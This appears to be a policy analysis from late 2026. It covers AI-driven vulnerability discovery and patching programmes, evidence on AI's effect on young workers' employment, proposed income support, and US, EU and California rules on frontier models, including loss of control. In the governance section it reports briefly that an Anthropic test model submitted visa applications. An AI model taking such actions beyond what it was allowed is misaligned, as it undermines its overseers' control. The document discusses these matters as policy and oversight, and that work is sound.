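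Such restrictions can only provide a temporary head start, and estimates suggest it is short. If China's AI companies are seven to eight months behind, as Rosen and Covino estimated in May, one of them would match Claude Mythos Preview in November or December 2026. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, published in July by CSIS, a Washington research institute, reported that most assessments it considered suggested China either already had models with similar cyber abilities or would have them in slightly less than a year, by mid-2027. The head start on Claude Mythos Preview is therefore probably nearly over, if it hasn't ended already.

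American competitors can end defenders' head start even sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had similar cyber abilities by May, and in June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with cyber safeguards. A stronger restricted model gives defenders a new head start on the flaws that only it can find. But attackers may meanwhile get models that can find the earlier flaws, so defenders who are still installing last spring's patches benefit little from the new model.

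Rosen and Covino add that limited access gives defenders an advantage only if agencies also share information well enough for organisations to patch in time. A hospital may patch too slowly to benefit even if its software supplier was one of the first partners.

### Whether early access favours large companies

Critics can fairly object that a private company decides who gets protected first and tends to choose companies that are already powerful. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counts twelve major technology companies among the launch partners. A small software maker might have to defend itself with a weaker model while its biggest competitor uses the best one, and lose customers as a result.

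Everyone who uses a program benefits when its maker fixes it. A two-person accounting firm gains as much from a safer browser as a bank does, even if it doesn't know that Glasswing exists. If a developer can give early access to only 50 organisations, choosing the makers of the most widely used software protects the most people. That justifies giving them a short head start, but not giving early access to a large company that only wants to protect its own network. The case for any preference weakens as the developer's capacity to provide access grows.

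Small organisations also run their own software, and updates from large suppliers won't fix all of it. In September, OpenAI announced subsidised access for water systems, electricity providers and local governments, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). *Daybreak*, the page for OpenAI's cyber-defence programme, lists $1 billion in credits for defenders. Axios describes these organisations as short of money, staff and time. Credits help with money, but a town with only one technician may never have time to use them.

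OpenAI therefore plans to reach many of them through companies that manage security for others. TechInformed points out that this shifts much of the risk to those intermediaries, which use remote-management tools to control their customers' machines. It cites a report that named the abuse of such tools as the largest threat campaign against computers and other devices. A firm that looks after 200 hospitals can update all of them quickly, but an attacker who takes over the firm may also reach all 200. These subsidies should come with security requirements for the intermediaries.

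### Programmes to speed up repair

The US government's main programme is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July under Trump's June order. According to the law firm Steptoe, it brings together the Treasury, the Defense and Homeland Security departments, the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its tasks are to stop organisations from duplicating one another's searches for software flaws, confirm that reported ones are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches.

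Avoiding duplicate searches could save a lot of work. If ten companies scan the same free program with similar models, its maintainer may have to read ten reports of one flaw. In Anthropic's records, Garrity found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts nonetheless doubt Gold Eagle can achieve what the government has promised, but think it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

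Identifying the most dangerous flaws could reduce the risk long before anyone clears the backlog. In the example with 1,000 new flaws a month and 300 fixes, suppose that 50 of the new flaws are dangerous. If maintainers choose flaws at random, 420 dangerous ones will remain after a year. If they can identify the dangerous ones and fix them first, none will remain, although the total backlog will still be 8,400. In practice, nobody can sort flaws perfectly, and an attacker can sometimes combine several minor ones.

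CISA has directed federal agencies to rank software flaws by real-world risk, and it stopped publishing its weekly list of new flaws on 28 September (Kovacs (2026), in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*). A long list is little help to an agency that has time to deal with only a tenth of it. CISA also wanted to help companies deal with an "AI-fueled avalanche of bug reports", according to Geller (2026), in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*.

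Britain has reported more concrete results. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, a Cabinet Office press release from October 2026, reports that two pilots using frontier AI helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities across government systems. The government is now extending the work. It could order repairs to its own systems, an advantage Anthropic lacks with open-source projects. These were only potential vulnerabilities, and it is unclear from the total how many an attacker could have used. Still, counting repairs rather than discoveries is the right way to judge such a programme.

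Anthropic wants governments to fund national cybersecurity agencies to handle 10 to 100 times today's volume of reports, and to deal with each in less than seven days. It also wants mandatory patching schedules for operators of critical infrastructure, adjusted to each sector because some facilities, such as power stations, can't shut down often for updates.

The proposal reflects the scale of the problem, but if agencies process reports faster, the backlog could just move to the maintainers. Maintainers already receive reports from Anthropic about six and a half times as fast as they fix them. Anthropic also proposes paying for open-source maintenance, and that money should come first so that maintainers have time to act on the extra reports.

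AI can also do part of the repair work. In June OpenAI expanded its flaw-finding programme towards automating patches, and said its models had already produced fixes for critical flaws in major browsers, network equipment and operating systems (OpenAI's *Daybreak*, 2026). OpenAI made the change because defenders had more findings than they could handle, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery*. Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its flaw reports when it can.

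A maintainer who receives a suggested patch still has to check that it closes the hole without breaking anything else. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10 percent of cases. If that rate applied to patches, 1,000 of them would close 1,000 known holes and open more than 100 unknown ones. Software would still be safer overall if the new holes were no worse than the old ones, and testing should catch some of them. But people would still have to spend time on review, so automation will probably speed up repair less than it speeds up patch writing.

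### When news of a flaw leaks, or a patch breaks something

In October 2026 the usual process of private reporting failed for PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. Security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, and the flaws they found became known as PHP2Shell. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

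Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, SC Media UK wrote in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

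The emergency response may have prevented much worse damage, though five days is too short to rule out undetected intrusions. The response depended on staff who could react immediately. The BBC can restrict its site for a while and restore it later, but a small shop whose website a freelancer built years ago may not have heard about the flaw. The case supports the shorter deadlines, since a secret flaw is less likely to leak in 30 days than in 90, and it shows why organisations need a plan for the period before they can patch.

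Patching software in a hurry is also risky. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The outages raised wider questions about AI's role in the stability of infrastructure, according to THE Journal's *Broadcom and CISA Flag Critical Cybersecurity Flaws* (2026). Only the NSA's outage is good evidence about patching, and the public has only one official's explanation of it.

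Whether to test a patch first depends on how exposed the system is. Suppose an untested patch has a 0.5 percent chance of causing an outage that costs a hospital $200,000, for an expected cost of $1,000. Testing would prevent the outage but take ten days. If the flaw is in a system that anyone on the internet can reach, each day of delay might bring a 0.1 percent chance of an attack costing $5 million. Waiting would then cost about $50,000 on average, so the hospital should patch at once. If the system is on an isolated network and the daily chance is a hundredth as high, waiting would cost about $500, so the hospital should test first. A rule that every organisation must install every patch within days would force the hospital to skip testing in the second case, even though testing has the lower expected cost.

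Temporary protection can make it easier to decide when to install a patch. In November, OpenAI and Cisco released a tool that blocks attackers from exploiting a flaw while an organisation tests the patch, according to Geller (2026), in *OpenAI, Cisco debut tool that lets AI agents safely block vulnerability exploitation*. A temporary block can also interrupt a service, but removing it is usually easier than undoing a failed update.

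### Hospitals, water utilities and equipment nobody can patch

Some equipment, such as a water company's 20-year-old pump controller, will never receive a patch because its supplier has closed or stopped supporting it. Anthropic proposes that operators list such equipment and isolate it, and that governments pay for replacements, starting with the most exposed and important. It would also require suppliers to publish the date support will end, so that buyers know how long a product will remain safe to use.

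Isolation can be simple. A data diode lets information travel in only one direction, so the pump controller can send pressure readings to the office, but nobody can send it commands from the internet. However, staff can no longer adjust the pump from home and may have to drive to it at night. Elsewhere on the network, ordinary precautions help, such as requiring a second proof of identity besides a password and keeping records that reveal an intruder. These work even against a flaw that nobody has found yet.

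Small operators also need people to do the work. Anthropic suggests sending them engineers and setting up regional security centres that several operators can share. CSIS wants Congress to fund help for local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If one engineer could secure 25 of them a year, 200 engineers would need ten years to reach them all, while restrictions on the best models seem to delay attackers by months. The engineers would have to start with the systems that serve the most people or are easiest to reach from the internet, and many small towns would still be waiting for help when attackers got models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

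## How far AI is displacing workers, and what income support is proposed

By November 2026 AI had not caused a visible rise in US unemployment. But employers were hiring fewer young people for office work that AI can do, and economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused. The answer matters for income support because most existing benefits go to people who have lost a job rather than people who never got one.

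### Young workers in exposed jobs

Most researchers first rank occupations by *exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, which is high for customer service and very low for bartending. They then check whether employment in the more exposed occupations has fallen behind employment in the less exposed ones.

The best-known results use data from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. They adjusted for changes at each company, so companies cutting all kinds of staff equally can't explain the result.

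*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that on a simpler measure without that adjustment, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Since November 2022, young people's employment has fallen about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grown about 10 percent in the others. If both groups had started with 1,000 workers, they would now have 890 and 1,100, and 890 is 19 percent less than 1,100. About half of the gap comes from growth that the exposed occupations missed rather than from job losses.

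The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than more departures. It is widest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Young people have also fared worse in work that depends on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers have fared better in work that depends on practice. These patterns are what one would expect if AI were the cause, since a model can reproduce a junior accountant's knowledge of the rules more easily than a partner's knowledge of the clients.

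Brynjolfsson and his colleagues still don't claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before many people used generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Their adjusted estimates now also depend more on how they set up the analysis.

### The workforce as a whole

The same payroll records show no widespread displacement across the economy, and other data are consistent with this. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab found that the share of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had hardly changed after 33 months (reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*). Yale's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

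In a study that Anthropic published in March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory used a monthly government survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30 percent who had no exposure. They counted a task towards exposure only if AI could do it and people were already using Claude for it at work, with full weight for automation and half for assistance. The difference in unemployment between the two groups had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT, although the survey could not have revealed a change smaller than about one percentage point. Young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, but this result was only just statistically significant.

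Denmark has better data on who uses AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official pay and hours records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users earned about as much and worked about as many hours as comparable people who didn't use chatbots, and the researchers could rule out an average effect above 2 percent. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

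This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline, but the records end in December 2024, before companies had the AI agents they use now. Comparing workplaces also misses work that moves between them. If an advertising agency's clients start writing their own copy with ChatGPT, the agency may stop hiring juniors without having adopted AI itself.

More recent data are mixed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in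 benefit claims from exposed occupations, but it did find more claims than before the pandemic from exposed workers with college degrees and from those in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The latest official figures show a weak labour market without mass layoffs. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though economists had expected them to add 90,000. The government also lowered its figures for the two previous months by 78,000 (PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026)). Unemployment was 4.0 percent.

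### Why the findings differ

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things.

| Study | What it counts | Main result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | People on ADP payrolls | 19% gap at ages 22–25 | Companies that don't use ADP |
| Massenkoff and McCrory for Anthropic | Unemployed people in a national survey | No significant rise | Changes under about one point |
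| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish pay and hours to 2024 | No effect above 2% | Work lost to other companies or to customers' own AI |
| Hyman and colleagues | Californian benefit claims | No statewide surge | People nobody hired |
| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates without work | No significant rise | Graduates in jobs below their qualifications |

Age explains much of the difference. If young people in exposed occupations make up 3 percent of all workers, a 19 percent shortfall among them would lower total employment by less than 0.6 percent, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that the national survey has too few people in their early twenties to settle the matter.

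Measures of exposure to AI also differ. In computing and mathematics, AI could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Massenkoff and McCrory found significant use of Claude for only 33 percent. A study based on theoretical ability may therefore count many workers as exposed even though their employers have barely begun to use AI.

Two Google economists, Iscenko and Millet (2026), in *The Trouble with Timing*, think the decline began too early for AI to be the main cause. They date the turning point to months before ChatGPT's release and blame interest rates, which the Federal Reserve raised by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026)). Their employer sells AI, but their point about timing is a good one.

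In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concede that causes other than AI probably explain at least some of the decline before 2024, since it becomes significant only in that year once they adjust for each company. But they note that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. Interest rates could therefore plausibly explain much of the decline in 2022 and 2023, but they don't explain the later decline well.

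A slow economy could still explain some of the rest. Two analyses from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis emphasise different causes. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in young people's unemployment in the bank's region to AI-related demand for labour. *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market in which companies keep the staff they have and newcomers suffer first, with or without AI.

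Hiring that never happens is also harder to detect than layoffs. French companies have cut permanent hiring of young people, with the largest cuts in occupations exposed to AI. But fewer contracts are ending too, and heavy users of AI employ about as many people as other companies (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*). A Canadian research centre, CSLS (2026), found that weak hiring caused more than 89 percent of a recent rise in youth unemployment there. The study did not examine AI, so this pattern also occurs for other reasons.

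AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but by less than the full 19 percent. The evidence strongly suggests that experienced workers have not suffered large job losses so far.

### What a lost job costs

Layoffs are expensive for workers, even those who find new jobs. In 2011 the economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter published estimates, based on decades of US earnings records, for men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff after at least three years with a larger employer. Over the next 20 years, these men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. For someone who had earned $60,000 a year, that is $84,000 or $168,000.

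Much of the loss comes from lower pay in later jobs, because skills that were valuable to one employer may be worth less to another. The figures apply to established workers and would overstate the loss for someone who had been in a job for six months. AI could make the losses larger if it lowers the value of the same skills at every employer. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman Sachs sees early signs of lasting harm from AI layoffs, with workers aged 35 and over worst affected and job searches about five weeks longer.

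Workers also lose income when employers cut hiring. Von Wachter and two colleagues found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9 percent less than those who graduated in normal times, and took about ten years to catch up. If AI has permanently removed some entry-level jobs, today's graduates may take longer, because an economic recovery would not bring those jobs back.

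### Forecasts from 2024 and 2025

Economists' forecasts range from barely noticeable productivity gains to a collapse in wages. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of the work in the US economy, and that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of that, or 4.6 percent of all tasks, within ten years. With average cost savings of about 14 percent on each task, productivity would rise by about 0.66 percent over the decade.

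Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh consider a more extreme possibility in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They imagine tasks ranked by difficulty, with machines automating the easiest first. If there are always enough harder tasks for people, wages can keep rising. If machines can eventually do every task, people have to compete with them, and wages collapse while output rises sharply. Wages could also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment in the equipment and buildings that make workers productive.

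In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Eighteen months later unemployment was 4.0 percent, so the low end of his timeline was wrong, but the five-year period doesn't end until 2030. According to Fairlie and Wu, OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now than it has.

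Acemoglu's 20 percent estimate is probably too low, because he relied on studies of what language models could do in 2023 and models have improved greatly since then. His assumption that companies would automate only a fraction of what they could has held up much better, as the gap between 94 and 33 percent in computing shows.

Employment data since 2022 can't test Korinek and Suh's worst case, because AI still can't do everything people do. The calm in the labour market so far is good evidence of how fast employers adopt AI, but weak evidence of what would happen if it could replace almost anyone. In October 2026, the labour economist Guy Berger was reasonably confident that AI would not cause lasting mass unemployment, but he expected costly transitions in one occupation after another, probably over decades (Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*).

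### A plan tied to the unemployment rate

Policymakers can prepare without knowing which forecast is right by deciding in advance what to do at each level of harm. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* that proposes such a plan for the US.

The proposal begins with measures to be taken whatever effect AI has on jobs. Statistical agencies would collect more data on how companies use AI, and AI developers and other companies would have to report how it affects their workforces. A small government unit would watch for early signs of trouble. States would replace the old computer systems that delayed unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

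| Unemployment | Main proposal | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone | Wage insurance, training grants, easier licensing, tax credits for companies that retrain staff |
| About 10% | Automatic extension of unemployment benefits | Monthly payments, help for the worst-hit industries, rules that slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support | New taxes, basic income, public wealth funds, more jobs in care and education |

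Capital accounts are investment accounts that the government would open and fund for every American, building on existing accounts for children. Holders could spend the money on retraining or moving for work. The accounts could also hold shares in AI companies, so that people would gain if those companies prospered at workers' expense.

Anthropic cites no trial of such accounts and accepts that they wouldn't cushion job losses in the near term. At a return of 7 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,400 in five years and $3,400 in eighteen. Either sum would pay for a short course but not for a year without work. Shares in AI companies are also risky, because a crash in the industry could cause a recession and shrink the accounts just as people needed them.

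Wage insurance pays workers part of the difference when they take a job that pays less than their old one. If a programme covers half the difference for two years, a bookkeeper who goes from earning $50,000 to $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year. This rewards people for taking a job quickly instead of waiting for one that matches their old pay.

Anthropic cites a US study in which wage insurance helped people return to work and paid for itself through lower benefits and higher tax revenue, as well as less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. The US programme was for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade, so it may not work as well for younger people, who are more likely to find another job without it. If a bookkeeper earns $10,000 a year less than in her old job for ten years, the insurance replaces $10,000 of the $100,000 she loses.

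Unemployment insurance normally lasts up to 26 weeks in most states. A federal programme created in 1970 adds more weeks when a state's unemployment is high, but it often starts late, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests extending benefits through an automatic trigger that would work the same way everywhere.

Under the existing trigger, a state usually qualifies for extra weeks of benefits only while its unemployment is also well above the level of the previous two years. If AI pushed unemployment to 10 percent and kept it there, the extra weeks could end because the rate had stopped rising.

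Studies that Anthropic cites found that extended benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families pay for essentials, both in the recession that began in 2007 and in the pandemic. This is better evidence than exists for most of the other proposals. But employers hired again after both downturns. If the old jobs never return, longer benefits might only postpone a change of occupation, which is why the framework pairs them with retraining.

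If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic proposes adding monthly payments for people whose benefits have run out and for new entrants to the workforce who have searched for work without success. Studies show that people cut their spending sharply when benefits end and that other programmes replace only part of the lost benefits. In the most severe case, these payments could become a basic income for everyone.

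Regular payments seem to reduce work slightly. In a US trial that Altman helped to fund, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. In the 2024 results, recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group, and their employment rate was two percentage points lower. This reduction in work is a much smaller drawback when employers don't need more staff.

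Cost is the bigger obstacle. Paying $1,000 a month to roughly 270 million adults would take $3.2 trillion a year, about three-fifths of what the federal government now collects. Anthropic mentions taxes on capital gains, consumption and the use of AI as possible sources of funding, but it isn't ready to recommend any of them. It discusses such taxes only for the most severe case, so ordinary taxpayers would pay for much of the earlier help. The company says it is willing to help fund what it recommends. Alongside Amodei's essay, it announced a $200 million pledge for research on which policies work.

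The most surprising proposal in Anthropic's framework is to slow displacement itself. If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic would support rules and incentives that limit how fast companies replace workers, provided these applied to every company. The framework cites Korinek and Stiglitz's argument for steering technology when redistribution works badly. It doesn't explain how officials would distinguish layoffs caused by AI from others, a distinction these rules would need more than any of the income payments would.

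### Whether unemployment is a good trigger

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent in November even though employers cut jobs, because 178,000 people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Only people looking for work count as unemployed, so the rate can mislead by falling when people give up their search.

The labour force had shrunk by a million over the year. If all of those people had stayed in it and failed to find work, about 7.9 million people would have been unemployed instead of 6.9 million, and the unemployment rate would have been about 4.6 percent. Many of them probably retired or left the country, so that figure is more an upper limit than an estimate. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted work had it, while Heather Long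 of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak".

Pay can fall without any change in unemployment. Hourly wages rose 3.0 percent in the year to November and prices rose 3.7 percent, so the average worker could buy about 0.7 percent less. There is no good evidence that AI caused this. However, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by Edlich and Slok of the investment company Apollo, finds that real wages have grown more slowly in exposed occupations since 2023, with no effect on employment. This result needs caution because the largest effect is among low earners, whose pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic and was likely to slow anyway. But if the finding is right, millions of people could lose income without affecting the trigger.

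National unemployment can also stay fairly low when unemployment rises sharply in one group. Massenkoff and McCrory imagine a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers doubles from 3 to 6 percent. That would raise the national rate by about 0.75 points, from 4.0 to less than 5 percent, and Anthropic's second set of measures would not begin. Reaching 10 percent nationally would take about 10 million more unemployed people. Unemployment among new graduates had already reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, according to Stanford's SIEPR, but they would wait a long time for monthly payments.

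The government publishes the rate every month, people understand it, and politicians can't easily manipulate it. Using it also doesn't require anyone to prove that AI caused a job loss. That is a strength for income support, since a worker laid off in an ordinary recession needs money just as much, but a weakness for a rule that restricts the use of AI, because an oil shock could trigger the restrictions.

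Anthropic recognises much of this and tells governments to also watch wages, labour force participation, underemployment and labour's share of national income. But it sets no thresholds for these measures, so they can't trigger support automatically. A better design might use several triggers. Longer benefits could begin when unemployment rises quickly from a low level, as the economist Claudia Sahm has proposed for automatic payments in recessions, and help for new entrants could depend on the share of young people in work. In November 59.3 percent of the adult population had a job (Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026)). This share falls when people give up looking for work, but it also falls as the population ages.

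### OpenAI's proposals and the bills in Congress

OpenAI has put more emphasis on ownership. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out goals in June 2026 that included sharing the gains from AI widely, and that Altman discussed with Senator Bernie Sanders a plan for the public to own part of AI companies through a wealth fund. Anthropic lists a similar fund among its options for the most severe case.

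A fund that owned shares in AI companies would pay out most if those companies became enormously profitable, which is also when many workers might need help. Until then it would pay little. If it owned 10 percent of companies worth $3 trillion and paid out 4 percent of its value each year, every adult would get about $44. If the companies became ten times as valuable, the payment would be about $440, still far less than unemployment insurance pays someone who has lost a job. A fund can therefore supplement income support but can't replace it without a much larger stake.

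Members of Congress have concentrated on data and training. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, from a research organisation that studies AI policy, reviews six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026:

- the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, Hawley and Warner's bill on reporting layoffs
- the Economy of the Future Commission Act
- the AI Workforce Training Act
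- the Workforce of the Future Act
- the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act
- the AI Workforce PREPARE Act

GovAI doubts that companies can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A company that cuts 100 jobs after a bad year and a new software contract may not know how many cuts each caused, and it might prefer to tell investors that AI made it more efficient. Layoff reports would also leave out the decline in hiring, where the evidence of AI's effect is strongest. Better data on how many entry-level jobs companies fill each year would be more useful.

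GovAI also questions whether pilots, grants and tax credits for training could grow fast enough if AI displaced workers quickly. In the studies that Anthropic cites, government retraining had mixed results overall, but people in shorter programmes linked to particular employers had significant income gains. Those programmes prepare people for jobs that employers are trying to fill, so they would help least when there are few openings.

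GovAI lists unemployment insurance among the things a fuller response would strengthen. Reforming it would still leave out many of the young people in the payroll studies, because graduates usually have to have worked before they can claim. Anthropic's plan includes payments that don't depend on a previous job, but the investment accounts would for many years be too small to live on, and the monthly payments would begin only when unemployment reached about 10 percent.

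## What governments have put first, and whether the priorities compete

Income support for workers displaced by AI is still mostly a set of proposals. Governments have gone further on attacks and on AI systems that escape control, although they have left much of the work to companies' promises. These were the main instruments aimed at frontier models in December 2026:

| Instrument | Biology | Cyber | Loss of control | Jobs | Does it bind developers? |
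|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US, June 2026) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| White House accord (US, September 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, but signatories are to hire outside auditors by 31 December |
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Yes | Only attacks a model carries out without real supervision | Yes | No | Yes |
| Code of practice (EU, July 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law |
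| Testing by the AI Security Institute (UK) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (China, September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lists the risk | No |

### Washington's cyber order and the accord

President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to develop classified benchmarks of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. If only the government and these partners had access for another two months, officials could have the model for three months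 before the public did.

Trump ruled out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement, and his order includes nothing on biology or jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as continuing to rely on voluntary testing and agencies' existing powers. It also describes a shift since Biden's order from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

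*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for vetting models, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the arrangement works. Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rest of the procedure.

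Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). CAISI looks at misuse and national security in general as well as cyber risks.

The White House accord came on 29 September, after a summer in which models from several developers had broken into real systems. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it with Trump, as did OpenAI's president. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

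1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. **An internal team** checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor** assesses the controls independently.
4. **A committee of independent directors** receives reports from the other three.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first committee meeting by then. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline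 for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor by 31 December and still have no completed audit a year later.

The Director of National Intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that agreed these dates. On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, but not on jobs (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of its vice-chairs is building a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches and misbehaving models. The task force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive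 sparks questions*.

### Where the law already binds developers

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

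The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with biological weapons and models that evade their developer's control. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a gang closely directs the model could fall outside it.

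New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. GRIP's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the strongest in the country. But the federal government opposes some state rules. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* describes a Justice Department task force created in January 2026 solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

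The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The code of practice, which explains one way to comply, names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Meta refused to sign the code but must still obey the Act, which allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue for these developers.

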